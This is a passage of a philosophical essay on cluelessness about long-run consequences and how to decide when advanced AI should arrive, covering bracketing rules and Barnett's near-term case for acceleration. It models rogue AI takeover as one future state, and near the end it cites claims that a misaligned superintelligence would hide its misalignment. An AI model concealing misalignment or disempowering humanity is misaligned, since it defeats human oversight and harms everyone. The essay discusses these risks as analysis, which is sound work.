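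People can reason about only a few categories of outcome, which limits how far they can break outcomes down to make each category narrow enough to value. Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of categories, so twenty features give more than a million. DiGiovanni's example is a campaign for the welfare of digital minds. Suppose it is hard to tell which AI systems are sentient, most people want tight control over them, and AI systems cooperate more with people who treat them well. Someone who knew all this still couldn't tell whether the campaign does good, because it might prevent atrocities against AI systems or weaken controls on dangerous ones.

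The catch-all is harder still, because the considerations people know about are not a random sample. People notice what interests them or what their friends discuss. Being eager to act makes them think of ways a project could succeed, and being too cautious makes them think of ways it could fail. If you knew your sample was too optimistic, you could correct for it, but you may have evidence of several biases without knowing which is strongest.

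### An effort to reduce AI risk

DiGiovanni applies this method in the model discussed earlier, which uses made-up figures to assess an effort to reduce AI risk. In the model, the future locks into one of four states, and the effort matters only because it changes their probabilities. "Rogue" means that AI systems disempower humanity and settle space with their own values. "Benevolent" and "malevolent" mean that benevolent or malevolent people lock in their values. "Other" is everything else, including a war that ends civilisation on Earth and leaves space to aliens, if there are any.

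| State | Change in probability due to the effort | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent | whatever makes the four changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The net effect is the sum of each state's change in probability multiplied by its value. DiGiovanni works out three pairs of cases within these ranges. The table below lists the changes and values in the order rogue, benevolent, malevolent, other.

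| Case | Changes in probability | Values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | −0.020, +0.010, +0.001, +0.009 | 0.7, 2.0, −0.2, 0 | +0.0058 |
| 1b | −0.020, +0.010, +0.001, +0.009 | 0.7, 0.2, −0.2, 0 | −0.0122 |
| 2a | −0.005, +0.010, +0.005, −0.010 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| 2b | +0.005, +0.010, +0.005, −0.020 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| 3a | −0.002, +0.0020, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | +0.0010 |
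| 3b | −0.002, +0.0004, 0, +0.0016 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | −0.0003 |

In both cases of the first pair, the effort works as intended and cuts the chance of a rogue takeover by two percentage points. The cases differ only in the value of a benevolent human future. The effort's expected value turns negative when that value falls below 1.42, so a benevolent future has to be about twice as good as a rogue one for the effort to do good. The threshold is this high because only half of the probability taken from rogue futures goes to benevolent ones. Nearly all of the rest goes to "other" futures, which are assigned a value of zero in this pair.

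In the second pair of cases, the effort makes takeover either more or less likely. It might backfire by, for example, making AI companies complacent. A rogue future is worth exactly zero in this calculation, so making one more likely does no harm in itself. The harm in case 2b comes from the "other" futures, worth 0.5 each, which lose two percentage points of probability instead of one.

In both cases of the third pair, the effort makes takeover slightly less likely. It does good if more than 37.5% of the probability it removes from rogue futures goes to benevolent ones. That share is 100% in case 3a and 20% in case 3b, so the effort does good only in case 3a.

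DiGiovanni uses two terms that he credits to Anni Leskelä. An effort has outcome robustness if changing its target in the intended direction would be good overall. It has implementation robustness if it does change the target in that direction, without side effects that outweigh the gain. In the invented example of delaying AI, outcome robustness depends on u, the relative worth of an AI-run future, and implementation robustness depends on r and on any side effects not included in c. An official could be sure that takeover would be a disaster and still not know whether delay makes it less likely.

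The model's results depend entirely on its ranges, and some combinations of values within them are more believable than others. Case 1b requires a rogue future worth 0.7 and a benevolent human one worth only 0.2. But if people lock in a poor future by neglecting digital minds, rogue AI systems might neglect them too. DiGiovanni treats the values of the four states as independent for simplicity. Someone who thinks they rise and fall together could reject Case 1b, but would still have to address the other two pairs.

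In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and William MacAskill also deny that reasonable ranges are so wide. They think no reasonable assignment of probabilities implies that efforts against AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how such efforts could backfire.

In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with DiGiovanni on the Effective Altruism Forum in summer 2026, a participant asked for a rule for what belongs in the set. He answered that nobody has a complete standard for setting credences, precise or otherwise. He roughly does what a believer in precise credences would do, but includes all the candidates whenever choosing one of them seems arbitrary. Two careful people can therefore disagree about which choices are arbitrary and end up with different sets. One may then find the effort worthwhile while the other suspends judgment.

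### Considerations that reversed earlier judgements

Part of the case for the empirical premise is historical. Greaves and MacAskill themselves imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, but would never have thought of bringing about the scientific revolution sooner. Faster technological progress long looked good for people. It looks worse if its main effect is to leave less time to prepare for advanced AI, but it may look good again in light of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth models. Early warnings about dangerous AI may have inspired people to found the companies now building it. If each generation finds that it was wrong about whether some actions do good or harm in the long run, the present one is probably wrong about some too.

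When asked in *AMA* for his clearest example, DiGiovanni suggested campaigns to get people to eat less beef. Many animal advocates thought these were clearly good until they considered that people might switch to chicken. Because a chicken provides much less meat than a cow, many more animals could suffer.

The participant who had asked was not convinced. He thought people had known about the risk but misjudged it. He had come across the problem early on, possibly in a 2007 essay, and a term for the danger of drawing attention to AI dates from 2011. He also recalled that effective altruists used to talk a great deal about undiscovered considerations, whereas their recent discussions mostly refine ideas from 2016. DiGiovanni replied that people had known about these risks only in broad terms, and arguably gave them too little weight because they couldn't picture specifically how things would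 go wrong.

This reply may be true, but it makes the historical claim hard to test, since one can describe almost any mistake about a known risk as coarse awareness. The list of reversals also comes without a count of the judgements that held up, so it shows that reversals happen but not how often.

Another participant thought that earlier history offered better examples of outcomes nobody had conceived of than the last few decades did. Alchemists looking for eternal life developed gunpowder, and they could not have foreseen modern warfare however careful they were. But someone else might have discovered gunpowder soon afterwards, and the first participant noted that research on historical persistence tends to find weaker effects than people imagine.

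### What short-run forecasts can show

People act sensibly every day without listing all the possible outcomes. DiGiovanni's explanation is that they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. Both are true of someone who takes a painkiller for a headache, but neither is true of someone who wants to know how a delay to AI will affect the next million years.

The second condition cannot be met because an observer will see only one history. In the third pair of cases, the effort lowers the chance of takeover by 0.2 percentage points. If that chance would otherwise be 10%, she would need roughly 180,000 histories with the effort and as many without it to detect the change from results alone. She could instead estimate the effect from an understanding of how AI companies and governments behave, as engineers use physics to assess a bridge before it is built,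 but then she would be relying on the first condition again.

Recent evidence on foresight about AI is mixed at best. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute compared expert forecasts with AI benchmark results and concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. So experts can misjudge AI progress even over a short period.

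This does not strongly support the empirical premise. The experts misjudged how fast a quantity they already knew about would rise, and they can now correct their forecasts because they have seen the results. DiGiovanni's argument concerns errors that nobody ever sees. A forecast of benchmark scores also does not show whether a faster or slower rise is good.

Accurate forecasts would do equally little to show that we aren't clueless about the long run. Even an extraordinarily good forecaster, whose probabilities were reliably within one percentage point of the truth, couldn't tell case 3a from case 3b, where the answer depends on what happens to a fifth of a percentage point. Near-term accuracy is still useful because it improves estimates of who will lead in AI and how safety research will go. Those estimates can make some versions of delay look clearly worse than others, but they leave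 the value of the distant future as unclear as before.

### Whether the unknown effects cancel out

In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, MacAskill gives essentially the reply from indifference, that the harm and the good an action might do through distant accidents cancel out. Nate Soares, a writer on AI risk, takes a similar view of unforeseen events. If he has no reason to think they make an outcome more or less likely, he keeps his probability the same but expects to revise it more in future. By this reasoning, an official considering a delay can ignore the catch-all and decide on the effects she knows about.

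DiGiovanni answers that the symmetry can't last. Suppose you start by assuming that the unknown effects of a project are balanced, and then discover a new drawback. The discovery is evidence about what else you have missed. It may suggest that more drawbacks remain, or that you have found the main one, and there is no reason to give these two inferences exactly equal weight.

This alone doesn't refute the assumption. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias can sensibly start with a credence of one half in heads, even though she knows the first toss will change it. But people have already discovered dozens of considerations about AI, and each discovery is like a toss. Even if the unknown effects were once balanced, each discovery should have shifted the balance.

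How far your credence should shift is largely guesswork, because nobody has measured how people discover considerations about the long-run future. Suppose you start with even odds that the undiscovered considerations are bad on balance, and then you come across a new drawback. If you were twice as likely to come across it if they are bad on balance than if they are good, your credence that they are bad should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. If you came across it only because you were looking for drawbacks, your credence should hardly change.

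Robi Rahman, commenting under the 2026 summary, thought this was good news and that, if discoveries reveal the direction of our errors, we should correct our estimates and act on the result. DiGiovanni replied that we do have information, but it points in several directions and its overall implication is unclear.

Later in 2026 he returned to this point, after several critics had taken him to say that people are clueless because of consequences they have no information about. He claims that people have some information about these consequences, but that it is ambiguous. Total ignorance would be easier to deal with, since people might reasonably set aside effects they know nothing about, as in the old lady case. Ambiguous evidence produces complex cluelessness instead. It also follows that ignoring the catch-all wouldn't solve the problem, because "AI takes over" would still be too coarse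 to value.

### Whether unawareness is worse than uncertainty

Greaves and MacAskill reply more generally that everyone uses coarse models, and that a finer one might change an expected value and therefore a decision. Learning which outcome will occur might also change a decision, but no one thinks it irrational to act before learning that. Rational choice depends on the information available at the time, so in their view unawareness threatens it no more than ordinary ignorance does.

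DiGiovanni thinks the comparison fails. Under ordinary uncertainty, you can specify the outcomes you are weighing, as the health minister could. But impartial value depends on what happens to every being in a particular world, so a label that covers many different worlds has no definite value.

But people often evaluate outcomes described only in coarse terms. "A week in Portugal" could include food poisoning or meeting a future spouse, and travellers can still choose between Portugal and Norway. Richard Ngo similarly objects that even simple real-world decisions involve unawareness and imprecise models, and that people are presumably not clueless about those. DiGiovanni accepts that judgments of impartial value differ from such decisions only in degree. But he thinks two options become incomparable once their ranking depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and that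 judgments of impartial value are well past that point.

The official can test this by filling in the details of "AI takes over" and "people stay in charge" in several ways that seem equally reasonable, then checking whether delay is always better or always worse. If it is, the coarseness of those descriptions alone doesn't prevent her from choosing. Greaves and MacAskill are right that unawareness doesn't automatically rule out using expected value. But their reply doesn't show that efforts to change AI's timing would pass this test, and they don't say how to value the catch-all.

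### Slightly better than chance

The official may not need much precision. If her instinct picks the better option 51% of the time, and the stakes are the same either way, following it has positive expected value. Lewis thinks the forecasting results described earlier support trusting such guesses, because judging which actions tend to be better is similar to forecasting.

DiGiovanni responds that nobody has direct evidence that instinct is reliable about impartial value. He accepts that success in near-term forecasting is some evidence for it. But instinct may track something other than the truth, such as which hypotheses happen to occur to people, and he also counts the results of explicit models such as his own against it. It is again unclear how these considerations balance out. An official who thinks that her instinct is right somewhere between 45% and 55% of the time can't conclude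 that it is better than a coin toss. If she appeals to a further instinct that the true figure is above 50%, she faces the same question about whether that instinct is reliable.

Lewis could fairly ask why anyone would go as low as 45%. Pure noise would give 50%, so an instinct that does worse than chance must be systematically wrong. DiGiovanni answers that biased sampling would produce exactly this kind of error. Someone who spends her career among people worried about AI will hear many more arguments about one kind of danger than about others. This is a good reason to distrust a particular group's consensus. It is a less clear reason to distrust every judgment about the long run, since people can look for arguments from outside their circle and allow for a bias once they have identified it.

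### Better theories and better forecasters

A participant in *AMA* asked whether people would still be clueless if they had a good theory of how movements shape new technologies. DiGiovanni suspects they would, because such a theory might have to capture too much to remain simple enough to use. But he mostly attributes cluelessness to missing theory and evidence, which people could in principle obtain, and he doesn't claim that they would first have to observe the far future.

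He gives a similar answer about AI. If AI systems became much better calibrated over a few years, that wouldn't make them reliable about the long run, for the same reason it doesn't for human forecasters. Sufficiently advanced AI might get around the problem. It might also fail, because even an ideal reasoner's starting probabilities would be imprecise or because some of the relevant information is permanently out of reach. He does think people are getting slightly better at predicting long-term outcomes, partly because they learn something about the forces that will shape the far future from living through rapid AI progress.

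This suggests a modest policy of learning more and leaving the choice to better-informed successors. DiGiovanni doubts that even this is better from an impartial point of view. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 on each of two estimates. With more research you would find a project worth +1 on both, and without it you would carry out a project worth +5 on one and −5 on the other. The first project is better than doing nothing, but it isn't better than the second on both estimates, so you have no impartial reason to prefer a future in which you do the research. Someone who strongly dislikes the −5 will disagree, but out of caution, which the comparison of expected values doesn't include.

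If only very advanced AI could work out whether earlier or later AI is better, the official would have to choose between the two dates without its answer, because she could not consult it until it arrived. She could still try to slow the irreversible steps that come after its arrival, and use the time to consult it.

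## 2025 to 2026: leaving out the consequences one cannot judge

An official who must choose a date for advanced AI without knowing its total consequences might base her decision on the effects she understands and ignore the rest. People often decide this way, as when a donor pays for bednets because they protect children from malaria, though he can't tell how they will affect the world in 2500. But it isn't obvious how an impartial person could justify ignoring some consequences, since they matter to her just as much as the ones she considers.

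In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to justify leaving out of a decision those consequences whose balance one can't judge, which they call bracketing. They accept that people are often clueless about total consequences. Bracketing differs from giving less weight to later people, which they reject. An effect next year can be harder to judge than one in fifty years, in which case bracketing would leave out the earlier one.

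### Two ways to bracket

Bracketing divides the world into units that each hold part of its total value. A unit could be a person, a short episode in a person's life, or a region of space and time. The value of any group of units is the sum of their values.

The official compares options much as under the maximality rule, but for one group of units at a time. Option A is *clearly better* than B for a group if A's expected value is at least as high as B's under every probability assignment in the official's set, and higher under at least one. The two are *clearly equal* if their expected values are the same under every assignment, and otherwise the comparison is unclear.

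The bottom-up rule works like this:

1. Look at each unit by itself, and drop it if the comparison is unclear for that unit.
2. Treat the remaining units as one group and add up their expected values.
3. Rank A above B if A is clearly better for that group. If the comparison is unclear there too, or no units remain, give no ranking.

The top-down rule starts from groups:

1. Find every group of units for which the comparison is clear.
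2. Keep only those groups that aren't part of a larger clear group.
3. Rank A above B if A is clearly better for at least one of these groups and clearly better or clearly equal for the rest. If the groups disagree, give no ranking.

Suppose that in Mogensen's choice between bednets and wishes, a net is worth 10 to a child and a wish is worth 1. Future generations get −100 if natural resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish, but could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 if she pays for nets. The future's expected value is then 5 with the wish and somewhere between −70 and 20 with the nets. Since that range includes values above and below 5, it is unclear which choice is better for future generations. Both rules therefore leave them out and choose the nets, by 10 to 1.

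Kollin and colleagues give a range of 0.3 to 0.8 in their version of this example, and this small difference changes the result. The nets now never make depletion less likely, so by their own definition the wish is clearly better for future generations. Future generations therefore stay in the calculation, and neither rule ranks the charities. Bracketing removes an effect only if it could be either good or bad, so an effect that is harmful or at best neutral stays in, however uncertain its size.

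### Where the two rules disagree

Suppose policies A and B affect people alive today and two future populations, X and Y. The outcome depends on some fact s about the future. The official has no idea how likely s is, so her set of probabilities for s includes every value from 0 to 1. The numbers come from Kollin and colleagues.

| | People now alive | Population X | Population Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
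| A, if s is true | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, if s is false | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if s is true | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, if s is false | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A is clearly better for people now alive. For X, A is better only if the probability of s is above 2/3, and for Y only if it is below 1/3, so both comparisons are unclear. The bottom-up rule drops X and Y and selects A for a gain of one point. The top-down rule considers all three groups together and selects B, which is clearly better overall because B is worth 20 and A is worth 11 whether or not s is true.

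Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down rule because of cases like this. An official who follows the bottom-up rule picks A even though she knows that B will produce more value whatever happens, which violates a principle called statewise dominance. She could bracket only when the total is unclear. But if her choice also has huge and unclear effects on a fourth population, the total becomes unclear too, and the amended rule leads her back to A, although nothing has changed for the first three groups.

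The top-down rule also has an odd consequence. Suppose a second group of living people also gains 1 from A. A ministry responsible for the first living group and X would choose A, as would one responsible for the second living group and Y, but a cabinet responsible for everyone would choose B. Kollin and colleagues accept this because X and Y together provide a strong reason for B that neither provides alone.

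### A defence of the bottom-up rule

Impartial Partially (2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, argues that they rejected the wrong rule. The pseudonymous essay, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026, was among the winners of a competition for replies to DiGiovanni's argument. It starts from the idea that reasons to help come from individuals. If the official chooses B, people now alive can complain that A would clearly have been better for them. Given what she knows, nobody in X or Y can make such a complaint about either policy, so she only has to answer complaints about B.

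The essay supports this with an example from Shelly Kagan. An infinite line of people has one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative, and each person then becomes 100 units better off. There is still exactly one person at every level, so the distribution of welfare is unchanged, even though everyone's life has improved. The improvement shows up only when the two worlds are compared person by person. Impartial Partially acknowledges that infinite cases don't establish the bottom-up rule. They do suggest that pooling people's welfare first can lose something important.

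One of the competition's judges doubted that the three-group example supports A even on these terms. If "Twiggy" is the name for whichever population would get 20 under B, then choosing A over B is certain to leave Twiggy 20 worse off and the other population 10 better off. All the comparisons are now clear, and adding them up under the bottom-up rule favors B. The case for A therefore depends on identifying the populations as X and Y instead of by what would happen to them.

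### Bracketing the effects of delay

The official's three estimates of how delay would affect the long-run future were +1.1, −0.3 and −1.3. If she treats the future as one unit, both rules leave it out, and her decision depends on how delay affects people now alive.

Their interests pull in two directions. Earlier AI may bring cures to people who would otherwise die waiting for them, but living people would also be among the victims if AI killed everyone. Suppose the average living person has 35 years left, a takeover would kill everybody, and delay cuts the chance of takeover by r. Let m be the number of healthy years the average person loses because medicine improves later. Delay then changes the average person's prospects by 35r − m years. With some invented figures:

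| Range of r | m | Effect of delay, in years per person | Result under both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 to 0.02 | 1.0 | −1.35 to −0.3 | Don't delay |
| −0.01 to 0.02 | 0.6 | −0.95 to +0.1 | No ranking |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.6 | +0.1 to +1.15 | Delay |

In the last row, the official is sure that delay makes takeover less likely. She may still be clueless about the long-run future, since an AI-run future could be nearly as good as a human one, but she no longer needs to judge it, because living people clearly gain from the delay.

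Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours work on near-term problems, because people are generally more clueless about the far future. That is probably right about charities. It gives less guidance on AI than it seems to, because the feared catastrophe might happen within the lifetimes of people now alive, and someone who cares only about those people could favour either delaying AI or speeding it up.

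DiGiovanni doubts the last row. In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, he denies that we are justified in expecting the proposed efforts to prevent extinction to reduce its risk at all. If delay is like those efforts, r could be positive or negative, and the result depends on whether the medical harm from delay outweighs even the largest plausible gain in safety.

### Drawing the units

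In the middle row, the official gets no ranking because she treats all living people as one unit. She could instead divide them into two equal groups. If the old have 10 years left and would lose a full healthy year by waiting, while the young have 60 years left and would lose 0.2 of a year, the averages are the same as before. But delay would change an old person's prospects by between −1.1 and −0.8 years, and a young person's by between −0.8 and +1.0 years.

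With individual people as units, the bottom-up rule drops the young because their interests are unclear. Only the interests of the old then count, and they favor no delay. The top-down rule gives the same result, because its largest clear groups each contain all of the old and four fifths of the young, and delay is clearly worse for every such group. So whether the official gets an answer depends on how she divides people up, even though she has learned nothing new about AI. The answer also depends on the people whose prospects are easiest to predict, who may not be those with the most at stake.

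DiGiovanni had worried about this kind of problem before the rules existed. You can say that you know bednets save lives and are clueless about their other effects, but you can also say that you know they slightly lower the chance of one particular wonderful future and are clueless about everything else. Fixing the units in advance stops people from dividing up the effects in whichever way suits them, but only if there is a good reason to prefer one kind of unit.

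Judging consequences person by person is an obvious choice, but it leads to some strange results. A reader of *Bottom-Up Bracketing* imagined an act that gives you a tasty snack and leaves broken glass in the ground, which will probably injure someone in a century. The act also has a large effect on the long-run future that might be good or bad. That effect could more than make up for the injury, so we can't tell whether the act makes the injured person's life better or worse overall. The rule therefore leaves her out, and you are required to have the snack. *Impartial Partially* replies that if we really are clueless about her life as a whole, she has no clear complaint, and that other moral rules forbid injuring people anyway.

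Buhler then asked whether you know that the snack makes *your* whole life better. If you don't, the rule should leave you out too, and then it gives no answer. The same question arises for AI. If advanced AI arrives earlier, it could cure a woman's cancer and then leave her to live for decades under a government she hates. An official who applies the rule to whole lives has to know how such effects balance out for at least some people. The official could instead apply it to moments of people's lives, as one of the judges preferred, and count the cure while leaving out the decades that follow. But it is harder to see why a moment should be grounds for complaint by itself when the person living through it might be glad on the whole.

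### People who would exist under only one policy

Because of the effect on births that Lenman described, almost no one born a few generations after a five-year delay would have existed without the delay.

Clifton, who was also a judge of the competition, raised this as a problem for the bottom-up rule. Suppose Alice will have a happy life if the government delays AI and won't exist if it doesn't. If never existing counts as a welfare of zero, Alice is clearly better off with delay, but a vast number of other possible people are clearly better off without it. The rule keeps all of them in the comparison, and their total is as unclear as the original comparison. The top-down rule has the same problem, because one large clear group contains the happy people who exist only with delay and another contains those who exist only without it.

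Using regions of space and time as the units avoids this difficulty. A patch of land in the year 2300 may have happy people living on it under either policy. If nobody can say which policy makes that more likely, both rules can leave the patch out. But Clifton concedes that regions don't seem to matter morally. He thinks we may have to choose between units that matter and units that produce answers. Impartial Partially would choose persons and accept the difficulty.

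Another approach, sketched by Michael St Jules in a comment on the essay, is to match people across the two policies. Alice is the same person in two possible worlds partly because her psychology has the same causes in both, such as her DNA. Different people also share some of these causes, so we could match each person who exists only with delay to a similar person who exists only without it. The comparisons for the matched pairs would often be unclear, and the rule could drop them. St Jules expects that without some such matching, the bottom-up rule would rarely guide action.

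Impartial Partially rejects such matching because, on a person-centred view, Alice herself matters, not somebody who resembles her. It also denies that people who never exist have a welfare level. Future people can still affect the decision, because if Alice's life would be full of suffering, that is surely a reason not to create her. Suppose one option saves a woman called Mel from malaria but carries some unknown chance of creating a miserable Alice. Impartial Partially holds that the balance really is unclear in that case and that a good theory should leave it unclear.

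That position is coherent, but it gives up a lot. DiGiovanni pointed out that although a rule can be correct without guiding action, the essay had claimed that bracketing would preserve guidance. The judges admired much in the argument but remained pessimistic about using it. An official deciding when AI should arrive has particular reason to share their doubts, since few decisions would do more to change who is born.

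### Going round in circles

Both rules can also produce cycles. The three policies below again use numbers from Kollin and colleagues, whose own example is abstract. The official still has no idea how likely s is.

| | People now alive | Future people, if s is true | Future people, if s is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Short delay | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Long delay | 0 | 10 | 20 |

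It is unclear whether no delay or a short delay is better for future people, so the effects on living people settle the comparison, and no delay wins. A short delay beats a long one for the same reason. But a long delay is clearly better for future people than no delay, by enough to outweigh the loss to living people, so a long delay beats no delay and each policy loses to one of the others.

Kollin and colleagues suggest that, when choosing from the whole list, an option is impermissible only if some other option beats it and also beats everything it beats. None of the three policies is beaten in this way, so all three are permissible. An official can therefore have a definite answer about every pair, yet the rule doesn't narrow her choice among all three.

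Cycles also create a new kind of money pump. Suppose the official starts with no delay, and someone offers her a slightly worse version of it. If she refuses, she can switch to a short delay, and if she refuses that, to a long one. Reasoning backwards, she knows she would accept the long delay at the last step, so she would take the short delay at the second step because she prefers it to the long one. But she prefers even the worse version of no delay to a short delay, so she accepts the first offer and ends up with a worse version of what she already had, with nothing in return.

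She can again protect herself by comparing whole plans, this time considering total consequences first and bracketing afterwards. The long delay is available to her and clearly better in total than either version of no delay, so she rules out both of those. She then chooses the short delay over the long one because living people prefer it. She avoids the loss, but bracketing would rank the short delay below the option she refused if she compared only those two.

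Kollin and colleagues don't claim that this is the final version, and they suspect it fails when the official could gather information that would make an unclear comparison clear, because following it may not lead her to gather that information. This is a serious gap in AI policy, where the chance to learn more is often a good reason to wait.

### A different question

Bracketing means treating the long-run future as though its good and bad effects cancelled out, while accepting that they don't. Brian Hedden objects to a principle that leads to the same approach. He argues that when two options are equally good for one person, another person's interests can break the tie, but they can't settle the choice when the options are incomparable for the first person.

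Kollin and colleagues say that Hedden assumes what he needs to prove. On their view, an unclear comparison gives no reason either way. Impartial Partially adds the case of an act that saves a life and also leads to either an enormous benefit or an enormous harm, each with a probability of exactly one half. We would save the life without worrying about the possible harm, so why worry when the probabilities are unclear?

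With exact probabilities, the official knows the enormous effects add nothing to the act's expected value, but when the probabilities are unclear, some of those she considers reasonable imply that saving the life does far more harm than good. She may still be right to save it, but she can't say she expects this to be better for the world.

Kollin and colleagues allow that bracketing may be a guide to what to choose but not to what is better. On that reading, it leaves the original question about AI's timing unanswered and addresses instead what we owe to those whose interests we can judge. That might satisfy a health ministry, but probably not someone who took up AI policy because of the next million years.

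### When impartial reasons give out

In 2025 DiGiovanni also applied bracketing to moral theories. Suppose the official could win support for a delay by lying to the public, and she gives equal weight to impartial consequentialism and a rule against lying. The lie is worth −10 under the rule and could be worth anything from −100 to +100 under impartial consequentialism. The average runs from −55 to +45, so her cluelessness about consequences makes even an obvious lie hard to condemn. If she brackets impartial consequentialism because it doesn't rank the two options, she is left with the rule against lying, so she doesn't lie.

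DiGiovanni's version is top-down and looks for the largest groups of theories that together give a clear answer. Impartial Partially finds this puzzling. DiGiovanni brackets a theory because it gives no grounds for objecting to either option, which seems to be a reason to drop it from the start. But under the top-down version, a theory that can't rank two options may still affect the result when combined with others.

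Moral rules like the one against lying give little guidance on when advanced AI should arrive. A duty to help the sick favours earlier AI, and a duty not to risk people's lives without their consent favours later AI, so appealing to duties may just produce a new pair of reasons that are hard to weigh against each other.

She could also appeal to a duty to help where she can. Magnus Vinding, who writes about reducing suffering, gives the example of walking past a stranger in torment, whom he thinks we should help even if we can't say whether helping improves the world overall. In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, DiGiovanni shares this intuition but on reflection accepts it only under certain conditions. The people or animals we aim to help must form a natural group, not one picked to suit the project. We must have good grounds to expect that we will help that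 group overall. And our help must not have large effects on others whose fate is about as predictable as the group's, if we can't tell whether those effects are good or bad.

He thinks that funding research into more humane ways of slaughtering invertebrates probably passes the test. Campaigning for veganism does less well, because lower demand for meat frees up land and so may increase the number of wild animals that suffer. Efforts to prevent human extinction fail the test, because he doubts that they reliably reduce the risk and because they might also affect many animals. He also finds it suspiciously convenient when people lose their original reason for a project and then find another reason for it.

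Vinding replies that caring about strangers can be one of our basic values, just as caring about family is. DiGiovanni answers that a special relationship is a reason to favour someone, but happening to be nearby isn't. Favouring some people may be easier for a government to justify than for a donor, because a government has a special relationship with its citizens. It could judge AI's timing by what happens to them without claiming to be impartial.

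### Betting on the best guess

DiGiovanni has also considered a wager. If rational people must have precise credences, the official ought to follow her best guess about delay. If not, impartial reasons permit either policy, so she seems to lose nothing by following her best guess.

The wager does have a downside if she has any other reason to choose, such as the interests of living people or a promise she has made. She then has to weigh that reason against the chance that her best guess counts, and the size of the future matters again. One set of weights in the earlier example gave delay an expected value of +0.34, on a scale where a good long-run future is worth 100. If that future lasts a million years, 0.34 is worth 3,400 years of civilisation. Even if she is only 10% confident that precise credences are required, the wager gives delay a value of 340 years, far more than the five years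 at stake in the near term.

Bracketing across moral theories doesn't protect her from this, because impartial consequentialism with precise credences gives a definite answer, so she has no grounds to drop it. She also can't use the wager to decide which answer to bet on. When she weighted the three estimates equally, her best guess was about −0.17, and with that value the same calculation comes out against delay by 170 years.

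## Early 2026: judging AI's timing by its effects on people now alive

An official who sets aside the far future must still weigh the deaths AI might prevent against the deaths it might cause. In early 2026, two writers used this comparison to try to determine when AI should be developed.

### The case for looking at the near term

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, explains why he defends faster AI by its effects on people now alive and not by its effects over billions of years. His argument runs roughly:

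1. Nobody can predict what a policy will do over billions of years. Even experts on housing policy, who have plenty of data, disagree about its effects over twenty or thirty.
2. In other fields people accept this. Almost nobody would support a ruinous war because of its supposed benefits over the next billion years.
3. Near-term consequences are the only ones that people can predict at all reliably.
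4. So we should judge AI policy by its near-term consequences, as we judge other policies.
5. The near-term benefits of AI, such as medical progress and greater prosperity, are enormous. The risk of extinction is very low, and delay would barely reduce it.
6. So we should accelerate AI.

Human extinction still counts under this argument, because it could happen soon. Barnett treats it as the death of eight billion people, not the loss of the whole future, since he expects AI systems to carry on a civilisation of their own. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during the longer delay.

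A simple count of deaths supports both verdicts. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so Barnett's "nearly a billion" looks too high for a decade, when the total would be about 620 million. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. If AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.78 points, and a five-year delay if it cut the risk by about 3.9 points. Barnett's first example cuts the risk by ten points a year and his second by a tenth of a point, so neither is close to breaking even. The proposals under debate may well lie in between.

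### How much Barnett can predict

Near-term effects are usually easier to predict because people have tried something similar before, but nobody has tried superintelligence or cured ageing. A cure might also take twenty or thirty years, and by Barnett's account the housing experts go wrong over that same period. In a comment under the essay, he points out that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, which also needed an industry to make liquid helium. He takes this to show that AI built only for medicine wouldn't be enough and the world needs general-purpose AI workers. But it also suggests that cures could arrive long after the AI that designs them.

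More research probably leads to better medicine, so the direction of the effect is easier to predict than its size or speed. People will also find out within their lifetimes whether the cures arrive, whereas they can't check predictions about the very distant future.

Leaving out the long run is less neutral than Barnett makes it sound. If the official is clueless about the distant future, that gives her no more reason to speed AI up than to slow it down. The case for speed comes entirely from the nearer-term effects, and she needs a reason to base her decision on those alone. Defenders of bracketing try to give one, but Barnett mostly appeals to common practice in other fields. Charlie Guthmann, commenting on the essay, replied that he doesn't find common practice especially convincing.

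Guthmann also thought that cluelessness depends on the question. Five million years ago, an observer could not have predicted in much detail how the arrival of humans would affect chimpanzees, but might have guessed that humans would dominate them and that chimpanzee numbers would fall. We can likewise predict that if everyone dies, there will be no people in a thousand years, but it is much harder to say how good or bad the world would be without them.

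Barnett's most vulnerable claim is that delay would barely reduce the risk. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them, and that language models have improved in the same way. He sees no evidence that the models are only pretending to behave well. But engineers could learn from plane crashes because each crash left nearly all of humanity alive, which an AI catastrophe might not. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, an attack on recent writing in favour of rapid AI development, adds that a misaligned superintelligence would probably hide its misalignment. He cites growing evidence, some of it from the AI company Anthropic, that current models are beginning to develop the situational awareness needed to do this.

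Another commenter, titotal, agreed with Barnett that people adapt to a technology as it spreads, but pointed out that they adapt more easily when it changes gradually. That is a reason to keep deploying AI, and perhaps a reason not to deploy it any faster.

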